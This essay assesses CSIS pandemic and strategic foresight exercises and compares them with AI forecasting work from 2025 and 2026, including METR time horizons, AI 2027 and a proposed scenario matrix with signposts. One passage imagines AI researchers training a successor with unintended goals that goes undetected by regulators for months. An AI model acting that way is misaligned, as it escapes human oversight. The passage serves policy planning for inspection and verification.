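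Planners ran dozens of pandemic exercises in the two decades before Covid-19, according to Stern, so it isn't surprising that one or two resembled it. American intelligence agencies had also warned of a flu pandemic or another large outbreak in their 2019 threat report, as FactCheck.org recounts in *Contrary to Trump’s Claim, A Pandemic Was Widely Expected at Some Point*. A coronavirus was an obvious candidate after the SARS and MERS outbreaks, and the WHO already listed both diseases as research priorities. CSIS still deserves some credit for choosing a coronavirus, because Stern says pandemic exercises had traditionally focused too much on influenza. But there is little sign that Brannen's group thought a pandemic was close, since its list of long-range trends left out epidemic disease.

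WUSA9's report contained one real forecast, which it attributed to experts from the CSIS and Johns Hopkins exercises. They said that in two weeks hospitals in some American cities, potentially including Washington, would be as overwhelmed as Italy's. Hospitals in New York were under severe strain by the end of March. This forecast was far more useful than the scenario's resemblance to Covid-19, because officials could tell from it roughly when to expect trouble. But the experts could have made it without an exercise, because they based it on what was happening in Italy.

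### Whether exercises change policy

The October session had almost no chance of improving the American response to Covid-19. The outbreak in Wuhan began within about two months, which was too soon for new vaccine research or a larger stockpile to make much difference. Earlier exercises are a better test of whether officials act on what they learn.

In January 2019, six members of a CSIS commission on health security, including three members of Congress, took part in another pandemic simulation with two senior administration officials, according to CSIS's *Clade X Pandemic Simulation Exercise* (2019). That November, CSIS's Global Health Policy Center warned that the United States was ill-prepared for a pandemic. Its director, J. Stephen Morrison, said in PBS's *I Feel Anguished* (2020) that White House officials had responded to the recommendations with silence and even resistance.

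Morrison had an interest in saying that officials had ignored good advice, but the government's own exercises provide similar evidence. In the year before the pandemic, they revealed shortages of hospital supplies and staff that officials did little to correct, according to KFF Health News' *Government Pandemic Simulations Over Past Year Highlighted U.S. Vulnerabilities* (2020). Officials knew the results but were probably reluctant to pay for masks and spare hospital capacity that they might never need while in office. Health-security specialists complain of a cycle of crisis and complacency, in which funding arrives during an outbreak and dries up afterwards.

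At the launch of *Twin Pillars*, Defense Secretary Mark Esper spoke about protecting military innovation, and the panellists came from defence, homeland security and technology policy. None of the listed speakers ran a hospital system or a public-health agency. The launch was a poor way to reach the people who would have to manage a pandemic, though it may have suited a report on emerging technologies.

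Exercises can also teach the wrong lessons. Almost three years after the pandemic began, Stern found that earlier simulations had correctly predicted overwhelmed hospitals, ineffective travel bans and poor coordination between levels of government. But they had underestimated the importance of mask policies, the speed of vaccine development and the political backlash to masks and vaccines, and had not predicted how the virus would keep evolving or how long the crisis would last. Their lessons would have prepared an official fairly well for the spring of 2020 but badly for 2021.

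Later exercises covered some of these gaps. At one in Brussels in 2022, current and former foreign ministers had to deal with misinformation and resistance to public-health measures. But some participants kept returning to what they had done during Covid-19, although the next pandemic might mainly affect children or attack the nervous system. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins center, thought many exercises were too easy because organisers did not want to demoralise participants. He wanted exercises to continue until the response failed. Nuzzo warned that players may give up if an exercise is too hard, and thought they should work up to harder ones gradually.

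A month after the workshop, Zalman (2019) published *Maximizing the Power of Strategic Foresight* in a National Defense University journal. She argued that quick scenario exercises usually reinforce what participants already believe about the future, and that military planners give technology too much weight as a cause of change. She was not writing about CSIS, but her second point applies to a workshop that took emerging technologies as its subject and traced its fictional pandemic to a laboratory.

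Zalman, who runs a foresight consultancy, was nevertheless optimistic about making foresight a regular part of planning. She noted that Royal Dutch Shell, which had considered a serious disruption to oil supplies before the 1973 embargo, recovered faster than its competitors. She also cited a long-term study in which large European firms that used foresight in their planning gained in profit and market value. Well-run firms may be more likely to use foresight, however, so foresight may not have caused the gains. The Shell case is more instructive because Shell could act on its own scenarios, while CSIS had to persuade a government to act.

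CSIS gained a more direct route into government when Hicks and Brannen joined the Defense Department in 2021. It is hard to know whether the exercise influenced their work there, since both had been working on defence strategy for years. Organisers could get better evidence of an exercise's influence by asking participants to write down their spending priorities before and after it, then checking a year later which changes had reached a budget.

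## What the group said about AI, and what its methods offer for advanced AI

The group was covering AI by 2019, when one of its workshop scenarios dealt with China's military use of the technology. Brannen and his colleagues discussed AI again in three publications in 2020, each time as one technology among many.

### What the group wrote in 2020

In the July 2020 review of long-range trends for CSIS, the team expected the pandemic to speed up the use of AI in health care perhaps more than in any other sector. Researchers were already using AI to predict the spread of the virus and trace contacts, and chatbots were answering questions on the World Health Organization's website. The team also repeated an estimate that AI could account for $15.7 trillion of the world economy by 2030.

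The pandemic had also exposed weaknesses in AI systems when panic buying of toilet paper and a rush on garden equipment disrupted them. The team thought trading algorithms might have caused much of that spring's stock market turmoil, and suggested that developers might train future systems on past crises such as the Great Depression. It concluded that society was still decades away from "automated systems that could independently run themselves".

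That was thin evidence for such a broad judgement. If a sales-forecasting program fails because shoppers have changed their habits, that reveals little about how soon a different kind of AI will work without supervision. Two months earlier, OpenAI had introduced GPT-3, a language model that could do new tasks after seeing a few written examples. Today's AI agents were developed from models of that type, but the team's entry on AI does not mention such models.

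In September, Brannen ranked the technologies to track between 2025 and 2030 by their likely strategic importance. Hypersonic weapons came first, then autonomous systems, then synthetic biology. He expected military uses of technology to evolve gradually, but thought some surprises were inevitable and couldn't be predicted precisely. This forecast, like the team's prediction of more protest, was too vague to act on. The ranking is more useful, but it doesn't list AI separately. Better AI can improve both autonomous systems and synthetic biology, and listing the two separately can hide this connection.

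*Promote and Build*, an October brief by Erol Yayboke and Brannen, deals with leaders who use digital technology to tighten their control or undermine civil liberties. AI and facial recognition had made it easier for authoritarian governments to watch individual citizens, and some were exporting their tools. Yayboke and Brannen saw the greatest long-term threat in the spread of the same methods within democracies. They wanted Washington to restrict exports of advanced surveillance tools to unfree countries and to promote international norms for the use of AI. They also warned that a "tech divorce" between the United States and China could affect how AI developed. Facebook had funded CSIS research on the subject.

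In these accounts, either people misuse AI or it does its job badly. The July entry on AI, the September findings and the October brief do not discuss AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend or that escape human control. Brannen mentioned "uncontrolled escalation", but he meant conflict between countries. The group may have raised the problem in its newsletters or seminars, which CSIS lists on its web page.

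### "Decades away" and the measurements of 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of how much work an AI agent can do alone. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, gives the same tasks to an AI agent, and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task at which the curve predicts success half the time. This horizon measures how hard the tasks are, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon may finish an eight-hour task much faster, and may still be unable to run unattended for a working day.

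Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the longest time horizon METR had measured as of January 2026 was about five hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next major update, which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. By then the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

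Agents do worse when a computer cannot check the answer. METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models for the research group Epoch AI on its own work, and none met its standard for employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons estimated from METR's benchmark with company data on real research tasks. At an 80 per cent success rate, the benchmark estimate was 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's.

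Nobody can grade the 2020 judgement exactly, because the team did not define a system that runs itself. Taken literally, "decades" means 2040 at the earliest. The team may yet prove partly right, since people still have to choose the goals and check the results when the work is messy. But an official who relied on the team's timescale would have had no reason to prepare for AI agents over the following six years, as they progressed to week-long software projects.

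### A matrix for advanced AI

The group's methods may be more useful for AI than its judgements were. The example here extrapolates from those methods to the end of 2028. Neither Brannen nor CSIS proposed it, and its thresholds are only illustrative.

The two variables are the speed of AI progress and the strength of international cooperation. Progress counts as fast if, by then, at least one company would rather do its research with AI alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues call this milestone a superhuman AI researcher in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). Cooperation counts as strong if the United States and China have a binding agreement that lets each check the other's largest training runs, the computing jobs that produce new models.

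| Future | Situation at the end of 2028 | Signpost by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress, strong cooperation | Governments can hold back training while researchers test new systems, but they depend on honest inspections | American and Chinese inspectors have each checked a limit on training at a data centre in the other country |
| Fast progress, weak cooperation | Each government fears that a pause would hand the lead to the other, and companies use AI to build its successors with little outside checking | An outside evaluator estimates that a leading developer is progressing at least three times as fast as its historical rate |
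| Slow progress, strong cooperation | Officials have time to correct bad rules, but may lose interest in enforcing them | Both governments require the same safety test before release and have set no limit on training |
| Slow progress, weak cooperation | Companies sell AI agents under conflicting rules, and a serious accident may come before any agreement | METR's longest time horizon has less than doubled during 2027, and the two governments share no rules |

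Governments would be unlikely to admit foreign inspectors to limit a technology that was stalling, so inspections suggest fast progress as well as cooperation. A limit that worked should also keep developers below three times their old pace. Slow progress alone could therefore mean either that the technology had stalled or that a limit was working, so the last signpost has a second condition.

By late 2026 the evidence suggested fast progress and weak cooperation. Lifland and colleagues cite METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and they were still calling for an international agreement. But this was a single estimate for one company, and Newsroom America describes METR's study as heavily redacted, so outsiders cannot fully check it. They would lose this signpost altogether if developers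 stopped giving evaluators access.

The growth rate of the time horizon is a better signpost for planners than its exact length. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's figures to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If such an error scales every horizon equally, it doesn't affect the doubling time, because it cancels out when one horizon is divided by another.

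However, equal multiples of the time horizon are not equally hard to achieve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. He recommended checking what the horizons measure whenever a benchmark adds longer tasks, as METR's now has.

A scenario in which AI progress is fast and cooperation is weak can point to an action for today. In late 2028, a company discovers that its AI researchers have trained a successor with goals nobody intended, and regulators learn of it months later. An inspector who could see what the company was training might have stopped it. That inspector would have needed legal access, and China would probably grant the same access only if inspectors could verify a training run without learning how to copy the model.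 Engineers would first have to build and test tools for this. The US government could therefore start by paying for that work in 2027 and trying the tools in the data centre of a willing American company.

The tools would be most useful if the United States and China reached an agreement, but the US government could also use them to supervise its own companies if China refused. Most of the money would be wasted if progress stalled and nobody wanted limits.

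This matrix has the same weakness as the group's four worlds: whoever picks the axes decides what will seem important. Neither axis covers whether AI systems do what their developers intend. A planner could fill in all four rows without considering this, so each narrative should specify whether they do.

### AI scenarios in 2025 and 2026

Unlike Brannen's four worlds, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) presents a single best guess about the coming years. Its five authors tried to be as concrete and quantitative as possible, drawing on trends, wargames, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI. They wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw it away and started again. Later they added a second, more hopeful ending that began from roughly the same premises. Brannen's worlds cover a wider range of political outcomes but include few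 dates or numbers that readers can check.

Lifland and Kokotajlo could therefore grade their own predictions. Their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that the measurable quantities had advanced at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. They had expected a score of 85 per cent by mid-2025 on a standard test of fixing software faults, but the best model reached 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annual revenue, at about $20 billion, slightly exceeded their prediction of $18 billion. They were broadly right that coding agents would begin transforming programming while consumer agents struggled to find users. The CSIS team's 2020 entry on AI covered health care, banking and call centres, but not programming.

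Kokotajlo and Lifland also kept revising their forecasts. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for full coding automation had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and added two forecasting methods, because they could not tell what time horizon full automation would require.

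By November, Lifland and colleagues all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. That is 13 years earlier than "decades away" allows. They put the AI-driven speed-up in research five months ahead of *AI 2027*. This does not contradict the earlier marks, which mostly covered other quantities, but whether the scenario looks too fast or too slow depends on what readers measure.

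General foresight projects gave AI a much smaller role. The Atlantic Council built its three written scenarios around Chinese dominance, climate migration and the survival of international rules. In its late 2024 survey, 58 per cent of respondents expected AI to have a positive effect on global affairs over the next ten years, up seven percentage points in a year, although 62 per cent expected the world to be worse off overall. The AI question was about the effect "on balance", so the results don't distinguish people who see no great danger from people who see a small chance of catastrophe.

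*Scenarios Defining 2035* (Alterman, 2025) presents three CSIS scenarios, in which China stalls, American leadership falters or trust collapses. AI appears mainly in the third, as a tool for forgery and disinformation. Experts from inside and outside CSIS commented on the drafts, and Alterman printed their comments, including objections, beside his text. For example, Kori Schake of the American Enterprise Institute doubted the assumption in one scenario that the United States could keep its dominance without global leadership. Readers can judge such disputes for themselves, which they could not do with the disagreements in Brannen's confidential interviews.

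### Speed, vivid stories and blind spots

Brannen proposed that officials rank risks and revise the list every year, but AI may change too quickly for that. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold in a year. In mid-January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. METR then estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for a new model, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and by 5 March Cotra considered her forecasts for software much too conservative.

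More frequent updates help but don't solve the problem. In August, even the most aggressive model-based forecast by Lifland and colleagues gave less than a 4 per cent chance to the speed-up they inferred from METR's November report.

Planners can revise whenever a signpost appears instead of waiting for a fixed date. The four futures should also go out of date more slowly than a forecast, because a burst of progress makes some of them more likely without making the others useless. But neither helps when preparation is slow. If engineers need two years to develop inspection tools, a warning one year ahead comes too late, so they have to start before the signposts are clear.

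Another objection is that readers mistake vivid stories for forecasts, as happened with CSIS's imaginary coronavirus. In *Three worlds in 2035*, Engelke, Lindsay and Saffo say their scenarios are "not forecasts or predictions", but readers can easily forget a disclaimer once the story begins. *AI 2027* was meant as a forecast, and people still misread it. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year for human-level AI, and that their median dates were somewhat later. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20 per cent chance and no other year more than 15 per cent, 2027 is the most likely year, but the event will probably not happen then.

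A probability beside the title or a second story with a different outcome would prevent some of this confusion. Scoblic and Tetlock's clusters of short-term questions go further because events can provide evidence against the story. *AI 2027* included enough numbers to show that 2025 was moving more slowly than the scenario had described.

Small groups of experts can also share blind spots. Six people at CSIS reviewed the trends for the four worlds, and five wrote *AI 2027*. A larger group is not necessarily more varied. The Atlantic Council's respondents came from more than sixty countries, but just under 55 per cent were American, and they tended to be older and male. Organisers can look for disagreement directly. Alterman printed it, and Kokotajlo and colleagues planned to award thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

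Agreement among forecasters is also weaker evidence when they all rely on the same source. The November update's forecasters all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, but they named METR's report on Anthropic as their biggest influence. If the report's estimate is too high, all their forecasts are probably too early. They would learn more from a critic such as Naam, who started from OpenAI's and Google's data, than from another forecaster who had read the same report.
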